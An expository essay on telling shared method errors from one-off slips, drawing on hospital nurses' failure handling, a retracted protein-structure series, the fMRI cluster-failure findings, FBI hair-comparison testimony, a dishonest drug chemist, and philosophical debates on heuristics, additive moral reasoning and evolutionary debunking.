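Whether a faulty method appears as noise or as bias depends on whom you compare. Team B's bent sight can't be detected from the back of the target because all five people used the same rifle. If each had used their own and only one sight was bent, four holes would be close together and one would stand apart. That would be a good reason to inspect the fifth rifle, although the odd one out is sometimes the only one that is right. A checker without an answer key can look for method errors in the same way, by comparing reasoners who learned their methods in different places.

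### Correcting a method error as if it were a slip

A checker who finds a wrong verdict may still miss the method error that caused it. The obvious response, correcting the verdict and moving on, leaves the faulty method in place to produce more wrong verdicts.

Hospital nurses often have to deal with failures in this way. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) recorded 194 failures during 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Most were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to keep caring for the patient and didn't look into the cause. Only 7% of their responses drew anyone's attention to what had happened, even though a single mention to a manager was enough to count. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which solved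 the problem for the nurse's own patients but may have created one for the other unit.

These nurses were not careless. Tucker and Edmondson had chosen eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, and the nurses had patients waiting and very little spare time. A checker with a long list to get through is under similar pressure, although missing linen is not the same as a wrong verdict, and someone whose whole job is to look for errors might be more curious about causes.

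Experience can also mislead checkers who share the faulty method. Suppose 5% of a reasoner's verdicts are slips, and the checker recognises 80% of them. Another 60% are wrong because of the shared method, and the checker recognises only 2% of those. Method errors then make up about 92% of the wrong verdicts, but slips make up about 77% of the errors the checker finds. After years of this, the checker could reasonably believe that most errors are one-offs.

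A wrong verdict is often worth more as evidence than as something to correct. Suppose a reasoner has either a sound method with 5% slips or, with a 10% chance, a faulty method that gets half its answers wrong. A checker with an independent key examines one verdict and finds that it is wrong. The chance that the method is faulty rises from 10% to 53%. If the checker goes on to examine nineteen more and finds nothing wrong with them, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. A checker who corrects the first verdict and stops there will never know which of these situations they are in. (The nineteen clean checks count against a fault that spoils half of everything. They count for much less against one that affects only a rare kind of question.)

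The FRC standard makes auditors presume that a misstatement found in a sample is not isolated. They must investigate the nature and cause of every misstatement they find, and project it to the rest of the accounts unless they can show that it is an anomaly. The standard describes anomalies as extremely rare, and auditors must do extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the accounts are unaffected. If several misstatements share a feature, such as a location, product line or period, auditors may check every other item with that feature.

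A feature shared by several errors is often the first sign of a common cause, and a checker can sometimes find that feature without an answer key. Suppose a checker suspects that the person who wrote 178 instead of 173 regularly reads a 3 as an 8. In a notebook of a hundred measurements to the nearest centimetre, about ten should end in 3 and about ten in 8. If the person always makes this mistake, about twenty will end in 8 and none in 3. If the person reads the digits correctly, the chance that no measurement ends in 3 is less than one in 30,000.

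The short tape leaves no pattern in the final digits, but comparing its measurements with those from a sound tape shows errors that all go in the same direction and grow with length. Unrelated slips would do neither. A checker who suspects the tape can then predict the error on an unchecked wall and test the prediction by measuring that wall with the sound tape.

Shared errors don't always come from a shared method, because a hard question can make people with quite different methods go wrong together, as some of Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A better test is to change only the method. Suppose someone measures several alcoves with a tape and gets wrong figures. If another person gets the same wrong figures with that tape, and both get the right ones with a new tape, the fault is in the tape. If the errors stay with one person whichever tape they use, the fault is in how that person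 measures. If everyone gets one alcove wrong with every tape, that alcove is probably hard to measure, and replacing the tape won't help.

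## Four documented errors in science and forensics

Most of the error rates in the examples so far are invented. These four real cases show how far a shared fault can spread, how long it can last and what eventually exposes it. The first three involve a faulty method, and the fourth involves a chemist who faked results in a laboratory whose tests were sound.

### Protein structures in mirror image

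Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, published five papers with colleagues on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes. All five structures were wrong, and the group retracted the papers in 2006 and 2007.

To find a protein's shape, crystallographers pass X-rays through a crystal of it and measure the resulting pattern of spots. The brightness of the spots isn't enough to work out the shape, so crystallographers sometimes add heavy atoms, such as mercury, which make the two spots in certain pairs differ slightly in brightness. Chang's group converted its measurements with a home-made program that swapped the spots in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference. Ma and Chang described this fault in their retraction notice for one of the EmrE papers. With the signs reversed,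 the calculation gives a mirror image of the true map of the protein. Natural proteins are built from amino acids of one handedness, so when the group fitted a normal protein chain into the mirror-image map, essentially every atom ended up in the wrong place.

Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, tested how easily such a mistake could go unnoticed. Jeffrey took good data for two other proteins, deliberately reversed the sign of the differences in the data, and ran both versions through standard software. The usual quality statistics were almost identical because the sizes of the differences hadn't changed. A sharp map could still reveal the error, since at a resolution of 1.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), only mirror-image amino acids fit the reversed map. At 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of the first MsbA paper, it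 is very difficult to see which way the protein's spirals turn.

One routine check gave a warning. Crystallographers set aside some of their measurements, build the model without them, and calculate a score called the free R factor, which is high if the model predicts the held-out measurements badly. The first MsbA model scored at the high end of the range for structures as blurred as this one. The group attributed the high score to disorder in the crystal and fitted sixteen copies of the model at once, which lowered the score by seven percentage points, to a value that looked ordinary. Jeffrey thinks this overfitted the data. The group had also picked the held-out measurements at random, and because the crystal contained several near-identical copies of the protein, those measurements were partly predictable from the ones used in the fitting.

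Each later paper had its own X-ray data, but the earlier structures influenced how the group read the new maps, so these papers weren't fresh tests either. Jeffrey also compared part of MsbA with a similar protein whose structure was already known. The wrong structure matched that protein much less well than the right one did for MsbA from one species of bacterium, but slightly better for MsbA from another.

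Work by other laboratories, including the structure of a related transporter, exposed the error in 2006, five years after the first paper. After reading the paper on that structure, Chang soon traced the problem to the program. The methods section of the 2001 paper named only standard packages, so a reader checking it for faults would not have found this one. Chang told Gawrylewski, a reporter for *The Scientist*, that the software's output had once seemed as trustworthy as a social security number.

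### Brain activity in people with no task

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity in many thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. With so many voxels, some will look active by chance. Researchers often deal with this by keeping the voxels that pass a first threshold, then checking whether any cluster of neighbouring voxels is too large to be a coincidence. The software is meant to limit the chance of finding even one false cluster in the whole brain to 5%.

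Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three most common fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took resting scans of 499 healthy people and analysed random groups of them as if they had been performing a task at set times. Nobody had performed the task, so every cluster that the software attributed to it was false, and the share of analyses with at least one cluster was the real error rate. The resting scans therefore provided an independent check on the software. *Cluster failure* reports three million analyses of this kind.

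Tests on single voxels kept within the 5% limit and were often stricter than necessary, but cluster tests exceeded it. When the first threshold was a lenient p = 0.01, one common set-up gave error rates of 13% to 31%, depending on the software package and the pretended task, and the worst combination of settings reached 70%. A stricter first threshold of p = 0.001 gave much lower error rates, though they were still usually above 5%. The main cause seems to be that the formulas assume the resemblance between voxels fades faster with distance than it does in real brains. Large clusters therefore turn up by chance more often than the formulas predict.

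The formulas had been in use for about two decades. A test with a 5% error rate is expected to produce an occasional false result, so one finding that fails to replicate is very little evidence about the test. Twenty analyses with nothing to find would give about one false alarm at a rate of 5% and about six at 30%, but researchers normally don't know which of their studies have nothing to find. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the work, explained that most previous checks had used simulated data, probably because real scans cost so much. If a simulation makes the resemblance fade as the formulas assume, it can't reveal that the assumption is false. The new test became affordable once laboratories began to share their scans.

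The 2016 paper originally implied that the fault affected some 40,000 papers, roughly the whole fMRI literature. Nichols came to regret that number and made a better estimate in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a pair of blog posts. About 80% of the papers had original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those set the first threshold at 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. The journal first declined to print a correction, saying it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) put the figure at about 2,500 out of 23,000.

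The data behind the 24% suggest that the fault spread through software defaults. Of 68 studies that used FSL, 53 had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM. Many researchers had probably never chosen the threshold, since FSL's default was 0.01 and SPM's was 0.001.

Nobody knows how many of the 2,500 to 3,500 papers reached a false conclusion. A strong effect would survive a better test, but a weak one might be noise. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2016), in *Which Findings from the Functional Neuromaging Literature Can We Trust?*, were fairly reassuring about the stricter threshold, which they estimated more than 8,500 studies had used. For the lenient one, they concluded that a cluster's reported p-value should be below 0.00001 for readers to trust it, although Eklund and colleagues warned that this cutoff may not apply to other studies.

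The developers of two of the packages replied. Eklund's team had found a bug in AFNI, about fifteen years old, while investigating why its error rates were often higher than those of the other packages. The bug got a lot of press coverage, but AFNI's developers answered that it had little effect. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017) agreed in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*, where they reported that fixing it in one example lowered the error rate only from 31.0% to 27.1%. They also conceded that quoting the 70% figure had given too pessimistic a picture. They could find the bug only because AFNI's code is public. But checking the code for bugs would not have revealed the larger problem, because a program can apply a formula correctly even when the formula's assumptions are false.

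Flandin and Friston (2017), replying for SPM in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, said that the cluster test failed only at low thresholds, where the theory behind it was never meant to hold, and that specialists already knew this. They seem to be right about the theory, but the people publishing with the lenient threshold didn't know about this limit.

Flandin and Friston also objected to the test itself. Eklund's team had given everyone the same pretended task, so if people's brain signals happened to rise and fall together for an unrelated reason, the software would detect a real pattern and the team would count it as a false one. In the 2018 paper, the team gave each person different timings, and the error rates didn't fall. The team did find a real pattern of this kind in scans from one site, Oulu, where signals from a large vein often matched the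 pretended task. This had raised the error rate of even the permutation test, an alternative that compares the data with rearranged versions of themselves and needs fewer assumptions. After the team cleaned the scans, the permutation test's error rate fell to about 5%, but the rate for FSL's standard cluster test did not fall that far.

### FBI testimony about hair

Until DNA testing of hair became routine around 2000, American prosecutors often relied on examiners who compared hairs under a microscope. An examiner compares more than twenty features of a hair from the crime scene with those of the defendant's hair. If they are similar, the defendant might be the source. Nobody knew how many other people's hair would look just as similar, so an examiner had no basis for saying that the hair was the defendant's, or for giving odds. As early as 1976, a leading researcher on hair comparison warned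 against naming a person as the source (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023, *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*).

In court, FBI examiners regularly went further. The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed old cases with two organisations that work on behalf of defendants. The four announced the first results jointly in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). They had identified nearly 3,000 cases and reviewed about 500. In 268 of these, an examiner's testimony had helped the prosecution at trial, and in 257 (96%) it contained errors. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made erroneous statements in testimony or written reports. Thirty-five of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the review found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had been executed. By 2018 the review had covered 484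 trials and found errors in 93%.

An erroneous statement here means one that claimed more than the science could support, so the hair may still have been the defendant's. Cole and colleagues point out that a 96% rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any rate of false matches from 0% to 100%. *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs* (Houck and Budowle, 2002) gives some idea of the rate of false matches. Among hairs sent to the FBI between 1996 and 2000, mitochondrial DNA ruled out nine of the 80 matches made by microscope, or about 11%. The true share of false matches could be higher, because relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA, so the test can't confirm that a hair came from one particular person.

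In the hair cases, examiners overstated what a match meant, and a match was also weak evidence. Correcting the overstatement does little about the weakness of the evidence. Cole and colleagues counted at least 129 people falsely convicted partly on hair evidence. Of the state or local examiners who had given evidence against people later exonerated, 61% had used wording that the FBI review would have called appropriate, such as "consistent with".

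The same figures cast some doubt on how far the FBI's habits spread. It had taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses, and the organisations behind the review feared that they had learned to exaggerate as well. But only 39% of the state and local examiners in the exoneration cases had testified erroneously. The comparison with the FBI's 93% is loose, since one figure comes from exonerations and the other from FBI trials in general, but it suggests that the examiners the FBI taught exaggerated less than its own did.

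Hair comparison came into wide use in the 1970s, and for decades the overstatements got past defence lawyers, opposing experts and judges who were applying the legal tests for expert evidence. The Justice Department had an earlier chance to catch them. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Department of Justice Task Force Review of the FBI Laboratory* (2014) describes a task force, set up in 1996, that reviewed cases involving overstated testimony from the laboratory but concentrated on thirteen examiners who had already drawn criticism. Starting with them was reasonable if the problem was a few bad examiners, but a review limited to them would miss many overstatements if nearly everyone in the hair unit testified in the same way.

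DNA testing eventually provided an independent check. According to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis*, a page by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the review followed the DNA exonerations of three men in Washington, D.C., between 2009 and 2012. A different FBI examiner had testified against each man, which made it hard to blame one careless person. The reviewers still had to read transcripts to find out how common the overstatements were, because a DNA test can show that a hair came from somebody else, but not that an examiner exaggerated the evidence against a guilty person.

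### A dishonest chemist with sound tests

Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012 at a state laboratory in Boston that identified drugs seized by police. The laboratory's procedure was sound. One chemist ran preliminary tests on a sample, and another confirmed the result with an instrument that separates a substance into its components and identifies them. Dookhan often skipped her part and judged samples by eye. She later admitted that she had sometimes added a drug to a sample to make it match the result she had already reported. She also forged colleagues' initials. In 2013 she pleaded guilty and went to prison, and in 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases she had been involved in.

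Retesting a few of her samples might well have revealed nothing. Police had seized them because they suspected drugs, so many of her guesses were probably right. If she had added cocaine to a sample, even a perfect instrument would have found cocaine. A better clue was that she got through far more samples than any of her colleagues, and some of them raised this with supervisors. Her downfall began in June 2011, about eight years after she started, when the laboratory discovered she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out.

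Dookhan's habit of judging by eye could count as a faulty method, but it doesn't explain the scale of the dismissals. The court dismissed the cases of 21,000 people without finding that they had been carrying something harmless. Dookhan had worked on all the cases, and once she had admitted to faking some results, nobody could reliably say which of the others were genuine. A dishonest person can therefore undermine as many verdicts as a bad formula, even when the official method is sound. An audit of the laboratory's written procedures would not have revealed the problem.

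### How the four errors came to light

The table counts verdicts that were exposed to each fault, which may be many more than the number that were wrong.

| Case | Shared source of error | Verdicts exposed | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Program that reversed a sign | 5 papers | 5 years | Outside key (other laboratories' results), then a direct look at the program |
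| Brain imaging | Cluster test with false assumptions | About 2,500 to 3,500 papers at the worst threshold | About 20 years | Outside key (scans with no task) |
| Hair comparison | Habit of overstating matches | 257 of the first 268 trials reviewed | Over 30 years | Outside key (DNA), then a direct look at transcripts |
| Dookhan | One chemist's dishonesty | More than 21,000 criminal cases | About 8 years | Direct look at the chemist's conduct |

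Routine sampling of verdicts didn't expose any of the four errors. The brain-imaging test came closest because it was a very large spot check, but it worked because the team had built questions with known answers. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the checker's answer key mattered more than the sample size. Direct inspection worked well for explaining an error once someone had reason to look, as Chang did with the program. It gave the first sign of an error only in Dookhan's case, where the evidence was a gap in a logbook and required no judgment about chemistry.

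Four cases can't establish a general rule, and these are a biased selection, because an error has to be found before anyone can write about it. Three of the four were found because an outside answer key became available. Without one, a similar error would still be in use and missing from the list. The list also omits method errors that a spot check caught within a week, because hardly anyone writes those up. It therefore overrepresents errors that stayed hidden for years before being found, and probably exaggerates both how long a typical method error lasts and how reliably such errors are discovered.

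We also cannot tell from these four cases how many such errors remain undiscovered. Suppose comparable errors all began twenty years ago and each has had a 5% chance of discovery every year. About 64% of them would have been found by now, so four known errors would imply about two still hidden. If the yearly chance were 1%, only 18% would have been found, and four known errors would imply about eighteen still hidden.

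## Errors of method in philosophy

Three of the four errors in science and forensics came to light through checks against independently known answers. Philosophers rarely have such answers, so a shared fault in how they reason could last much longer.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in the book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) that several errors of method in philosophy have lasted for centuries. Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and asking what they would naturally say about it. If the theory gives a different answer, they treat the case as a counterexample and reject or amend the theory. Williamson thinks many of these natural answers come from unconscious heuristics that nearly everyone shares. The heuristics are sometimes wrong, so philosophers may have rejected true theories.

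### Small changes don't matter

In an example from Williamson's *Heuristics* (2023), a draft of the book's first chapter, a man wolf-whistles at Mary in London, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. Asked where Mary was when she slapped him, a reader would naturally say London. But the story gives her location only before the step. The reader assumes that one step doesn't take a person out of a city, which is nearly always true but fails when someone steps across the city's boundary.

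Williamson sums up what he calls the *persistence heuristic* as "Small changes don't matter". People use it when they assume that yesterday's president is still president today, expect a second apple from the same tree to be as sour as the first, or count a ship as the same ship after a carpenter replaces a plank. Nobody could manage without it, because they would have to recheck everything all the time.

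The heuristic causes trouble when someone applies it over and over, as in the ancient sorites paradox (from the Greek word for a heap):

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. If 10,000 grains make a heap, so do 9,999.
3. If 9,999 grains make a heap, so do 9,998.
4. The argument continues like this, one grain at a time, for 9,999 steps in all.
5. So one grain makes a heap.

In the sorites paradox, the starting point is true and the conclusion is false, yet every step feels safe because anyone who imagines taking a grain from a heap still pictures a heap. Williamson holds that one of the steps is false, although nobody can know which.

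Suppose that the smallest possible heap has 500 grains. Then the only false step is the one from 500 to 499, and the heuristic is right about the other 9,998. But every later verdict depends on that step, so the reasoner wrongly calls all 499 smaller collections heaps. A checker who sampled twenty of the steps, and could recognise the false one on sight, would have about a 1 in 500 chance of finding it, whereas one who looked only at the final verdict would know at once that something had gone wrong.

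Nobody falls for the same argument about "at least 500 grains", because the boundary is obvious and people stop applying the heuristic near it. No boundary comes to mind for "heap", for "bald", or for "red" in a series of shades that runs to yellow in steps too small to see.

Some philosophers have responded to these paradoxes by changing logic, such as by giving up the rule that every statement is either true or false. If Williamson is right, they revised logic to fit the results of a rule of thumb. The heuristic may also have influenced arguments about what is possible. A table could surely have been made from slightly different wood. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that it could have been made from entirely different wood, but many people think that would have been another table. Nathan Salmón used a series like this to argue against the logical principle that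 whatever could have been possible is possible. Williamson attributes the appeal of Salmón's premises to the persistence heuristic, while Salmón denies that the argument relies on sorites reasoning.

### A rule for "if" that contradicts itself

Williamson's second main example is the *suppositional heuristic*. To judge a sentence of the form "If A, then C", people suppose that A is true, judge C on that supposition, and give the whole sentence the same verdict. For example, Mary has a lottery ticket with a prize of a million pounds. Most people accept "If Mary's ticket wins, she will get lots of money", reject "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose", and have no opinion on "If Mary's ticket wins, she will buy a new house" unless they know something about her plans.

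Williamson shows that the rule, though it seems harmless, gives contradictory answers whenever A contains a hidden contradiction. One example is the sentence "If n is the largest prime number, there is a prime larger than n". Suppose that n is the largest prime. If we multiply all the primes up to n together and add one, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors must all be larger than n. A larger prime therefore exists, and the rule leads us to accept the sentence. But it follows just as validly from the same supposition that there is no larger prime, so the rule also leads us to reject the sentence.

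Mathematicians avoid the contradiction by recording the second result as "If n is the largest prime, there is no larger prime", rather than as a denial of the first. Together the two sentences prove that there is no largest prime.

The heuristic also fails for probabilities. It equates the probability of "If A, then C" with the probability of C given A. David Lewis proved in 1976 that if the two were always equal, there could never be three mutually exclusive possibilities that each had some chance of happening, but a roll of an ordinary die has six. Philosophers have worked hard to get around Lewis's proof. Williamson thinks this is the wrong reaction, because a quick rule of thumb was never going to be exactly right.

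The affected verdicts include most of the evidence about what "if" means. On the simplest theory, "If A, then C" is false only when A is true and C is false. "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose" is then true whenever the ticket loses, so in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the probability that the sentence is true is 99.9999%. The heuristic gives a probability of zero. Examples like this seem to refute the simple theory decisively. Williamson replies that an inconsistent heuristic will produce apparent counterexamples to every theory of "if", including the correct one. This could help explain why "if" has puzzled logicians for more than two thousand years. His reply weakens the case against the simple theory but doesn't show that the theory is true.

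### Why closer scrutiny may not help

Philosophers catch careless mistakes about well-known examples fairly quickly, because a verdict usually gains acceptance only if many people find it convincing for themselves. But *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, the second chapter of Williamson (2023), argues that scrutiny is little use if it relies on the heuristic under suspicion, because thinking for longer only means applying that heuristic more carefully. For example, someone who doubts the 4,000th step of the heap argument will picture 6,001 grains, remove one, and still see a heap.

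Williamson's remedy comes from statistics. Greco's *Biting Bullets* explains it with the example of a biologist who records the growth of plants along with their sunlight, water and soil nutrients. If the biologist has 100 measurements, a formula with 100 adjustable numbers can match all of them, including the wrong ones, but it will predict the next plant's growth poorly. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. A simpler formula misses some of the measurements, and a badly mistaken measurement is more likely to stand out. Williamson thinks philosophers overfit when they add a clause to a theory for every counterexample. With enough clauses, the theory fits every verdict, so the wrong ones no longer stand out.

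Preferring simple theories is therefore a way to find suspicious verdicts without already knowing which verdicts are correct. It can help when a heuristic fails in a few odd cases, as Williamson's heuristics mostly seem to, but not when a method distorts every verdict in the same way. For example, if a measuring tape is 2% short, its readings lie on a straight line when plotted against the true lengths, so a simple formula fits them all and none stands out.

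### Adding up moral factors

Moral philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one respect. The best-known pair, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, comes from James Rachels (1975). Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels expects readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. If typical killings are worse than typical failures to save, he argues, the reason must be something else, such as the motive.

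If this conclusion is true, there should be no moral objection to a doctor ending a patient's life where it would be permissible to let the patient die, and failing to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition and measles should cause an outcry. It would also remove one of the main objections to consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

Shelly Kagan, in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), objected that Rachels's inference relies on an unstated assumption that if a factor matters morally at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traced this assumption to an additive view of morality, in which each factor contributes its own amount and the total determines how good or bad the act is.

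Some invented scores show what goes wrong if wrongness doesn't simply add up. Suppose letting someone die scores 1 for wrongness, killing scores 6, and a plot to profit from the death adds 9. By addition, Jones scores 10 and Smith scores 15, so if killing mattered we should see a gap of 5. But if wrongness has a maximum of 10, both men score 10, even though killing is 5 points worse than letting die when there is no plot. So we can't tell from Rachels's pair whether killing never makes an act worse or just doesn't make this act any worse.

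Kagan also pointed out that other pairs give the opposite result. One driver doesn't stop for a badly injured stranger because the delay would make her lose a valuable contract. Another doesn't brake for a stranger in the road, for the same reason. Many people would say that the second driver behaves far worse. If a single pair could settle the general question, the drivers would prove that killing is worse than letting die, and Smith and Jones would prove that it isn't. Kagan also asked why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. If they were multiplied, one factor could cancel another completely, as self-defence might cancel the wrongness of a killing.

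If the additive assumption is false, every argument that infers a factor's general importance from one pair of cases loses its support. *The Significance of Value Additivity* describes arguments from contrasting cases as pervasive in moral philosophy, though controversial. A second pair may add less support than it appears to. For example, a pair in which one brother poisons their father and the other lets him die by withholding an antidote seems to confirm Rachels's conclusion, but it has the same wicked motive as the first pair and needs the same assumption. Arguments for the opposite conclusion have the same fault, since a pair in which killing looks worse doesn't show that killing is always worse.

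The additive fallacy removes the support from many verdicts at once, but perhaps only a few of them are false. A conclusion can be true even though the argument for it fails, and Rachels may be right about killing. If two cases differ only in one factor and one is clearly worse, the factor still matters at least in that pair.

Williamson includes adding up reasons among the heuristics, and gives an example that is easier to check than a moral one. Someone draws a number from 1 to 12 at random, and you must bet on whether it is odd or even. One reliable informant says that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, and another says that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12. Each report on its own makes "even" 75% likely. Adding the two reasons together would strengthen the case for "even", but if both reports are true, the number must be 7. Williamson notes that a court makes the same mistake, and may badly underestimate what happened,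 if it assesses discrimination against a black woman by adding a penalty for her race to a penalty for her sex.

The best defence of paired cases is that they are moral philosophy's version of a controlled experiment. Killers usually have worse motives than people who fail to save someone, so comparing typical cases reveals little about killing itself. A defender can assume as a first guess that moral factors simply add up, then test this by repeating the comparison in different settings, with and without malice, and at high and low cost to the agent. If killing is worse in all of them, the guess is good enough. If the difference appears in only some of them, the pattern shows which factors interact.

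A more ambitious defender may say that if a factor's weight changes, the factor has been badly described. Perhaps what matters is killing someone who poses no threat and hasn't consented, and that always counts for the same amount. This might be true in some cases, but a philosopher who is free to redescribe the factor whenever a pair of cases doesn't fit can reconcile addition with any evidence, which is overfitting again. The modest defence, which keeps the paired cases but doesn't generalise from one pair to all the others, seems stronger.

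### Reflection with contaminated tools

A philosopher can stop committing the fault that Kagan describes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, describes one that would be much harder to escape, because it affects the judgments people use to correct their other judgments.

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, or right or wrong, independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. An animal inclined to harm its own young would leave few descendants, and humans in nearly every culture think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. They also tend to think that their survival matters and that they should return favours. If humans had evolved to live like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's infants, and if humans had evolved like social insects,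 they might care about their own survival only when it helped the community.

A realist has to explain how the evolution of our values relates to the moral truth. Street argues that if there is no relation, relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck.

People can only assess a value by comparing it with their other values and with the facts, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If natural selection distorted all the values people started with, it also distorted the ones they use to check the others. Street compares this to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". Reflection may therefore fail to correct people's values, although Street agrees that it has changed them a great deal.

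A crude model shows when reflection could still help. Suppose eleven considerations bear on a moral question, and each independently points the right way 60% of the time. Someone who follows the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each consideration points the right way only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, so reflection makes matters worse. If all eleven come from a single inherited attitude, following the majority is no better than following any one of them. Reflection therefore needs starting judgments that have some connection with the truth and errors that are at least partly independent. Realists who deny any relation between selection and moral truth can't assume even that connection.

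Street finds it far-fetched that most human values are mistaken, and blames realism for that conclusion. If what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, then natural selection helped shape the truth about value as well as beliefs about it, so it couldn't have led those beliefs away from an independent truth. Selection's influence on beliefs about value is therefore an error of method only if realism is correct.

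Realists can claim that selection favoured true moral beliefs. Derek Parfit suggested that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Sharon Street has a simpler explanation. Ancestors who felt they should return favours did so and gained allies, whether or not the feeling was correct. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface works in much the same way. The truth of the moral belief seems to add nothing to this explanation.

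In a leading realist reply, David Enoch accepts that selection didn't track moral truth but appeals to a third factor that connects the two. Selection led people to value survival, and survival is in fact at least somewhat good, so selection pushed people roughly towards the truth even though the truth had no influence on it. This reply relies on the belief that survival is good, which selection would have produced whether or not it was true. It therefore resembles Roxanne's bootstrapping with the fuel gauge, and realists can defend it as Van Cleve defended bootstrapping, by saying that the alternative is to doubt nearly everything.

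*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, sets out a related response that it calls common. If Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief. But it seems crazy to say that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes. Street could accept this wider conclusion or look for a difference between the two kinds of reason. For many ordinary beliefs the difference is obvious, because an ancestor with false beliefs about cliffs and predators was likely to die young. False beliefs about value did not add to that danger if they led to the same behaviour, and the same may be true of many other beliefs that philosophers argue about.

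### What agreement and contradiction reveal

Experimental philosophers survey people about the imaginary cases that philosophers use. In the early 2000s, some reported that verdicts varied with ethnicity and gender, which suggested that professional philosophers had mistaken their own group's habits for the truth. Many early results didn't hold up in more careful studies. Williamson cites Joshua Knobe (2021), among others, for the finding that professional and lay verdicts mostly match once experimenters check that people have understood the case.

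Widespread agreement is good evidence against personal slips. It also counts against the suspicion that philosophers pick up their verdicts in graduate school, since people who never went there give much the same answers. But it doesn't show whether people share a sound ability or a faulty heuristic. If either would lead 90% of people to agree, finding 90% agreement doesn't change the odds between them. If nearly all humans use the persistence heuristic, any errors it causes would tend to appear in every country surveyed, even if the survey covered fifty.

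Contradictions are more useful. The heap argument ends in an absurdity that anyone can recognise. The suppositional heuristic leads people to both accept and reject the same sentence about primes, and the additive assumption implies that killing is both worse and no worse than letting die. Williamson gives another example involving belief reports. A cricket fan says that Mike Brearley, the former England captain, was never a professional philosopher, but that J.M. Brearley, who once lectured at Newcastle, was. They are the same man. If Brearley overhears this and reports it in the usual way, he will conclude that the fan believes both that Brearley was a professional philosopher and that he never was, even though the fan's logic may be sound.

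Philosophers could see these faults without knowing their source, because a contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what. The absurdity of the heap paradox was obvious in antiquity, but philosophers have variously blamed one of the steps, the meaning of "heap" and the laws of logic. Williamson's diagnosis is recent, and many philosophers reject it.

If a method is wrong but consistent, no contradiction will reveal the error. A person can value survival, family and returning favours without contradiction, even if natural selection led humans away from the moral truth. Known examples of faulty methods probably include too few of this kind, because philosophers often notice a heuristic only when it produces a paradox.

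### Can a verdict that everyone shares be wrong?

Several respondents to Williamson's book accept that people rely on heuristics but question how much follows from that. At a University of Barcelona seminar in December 2025, *On The Argument from Heuristics*, the speakers presented joint work with Sabina Domínguez-Parrado on the inference from "this verdict comes from a fallible heuristic" to "this verdict is no reason to revise a theory". They proposed a way to reject Williamson's version while accepting some other arguments of that type, and called for more attention to the features of each heuristic. That seems right. In the heap example, the persistence heuristic was correct in 9,998 of 9,999 steps, so the fact that a verdict came from it would, on its own, be a very poor reason to doubt the verdict. A critic also needs a reason to think the case is one of the rare failures.

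Greco (2025), in a review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, calls Williamson a "paradigmatic bullet biter", meaning someone who accepts strange consequences for the sake of a simple theory. Greco's earlier essay is largely sympathetic to the practice. It uses a standard model of belief, in which a person who learns that a die has landed on a prime number gives 2, 3 and 5 a probability of one third each. The model makes definite predictions about the person's bets, but it can't represent someone who isn't sure whether 4 is prime. If a modeller adds possibilities in which 4 is prime, the model predicts almost nothing about those bets. A reader of the essay replied that a rigid theory can be just as useless if it implies that there is an exact boundary but nobody can know anything useful about where it lies.

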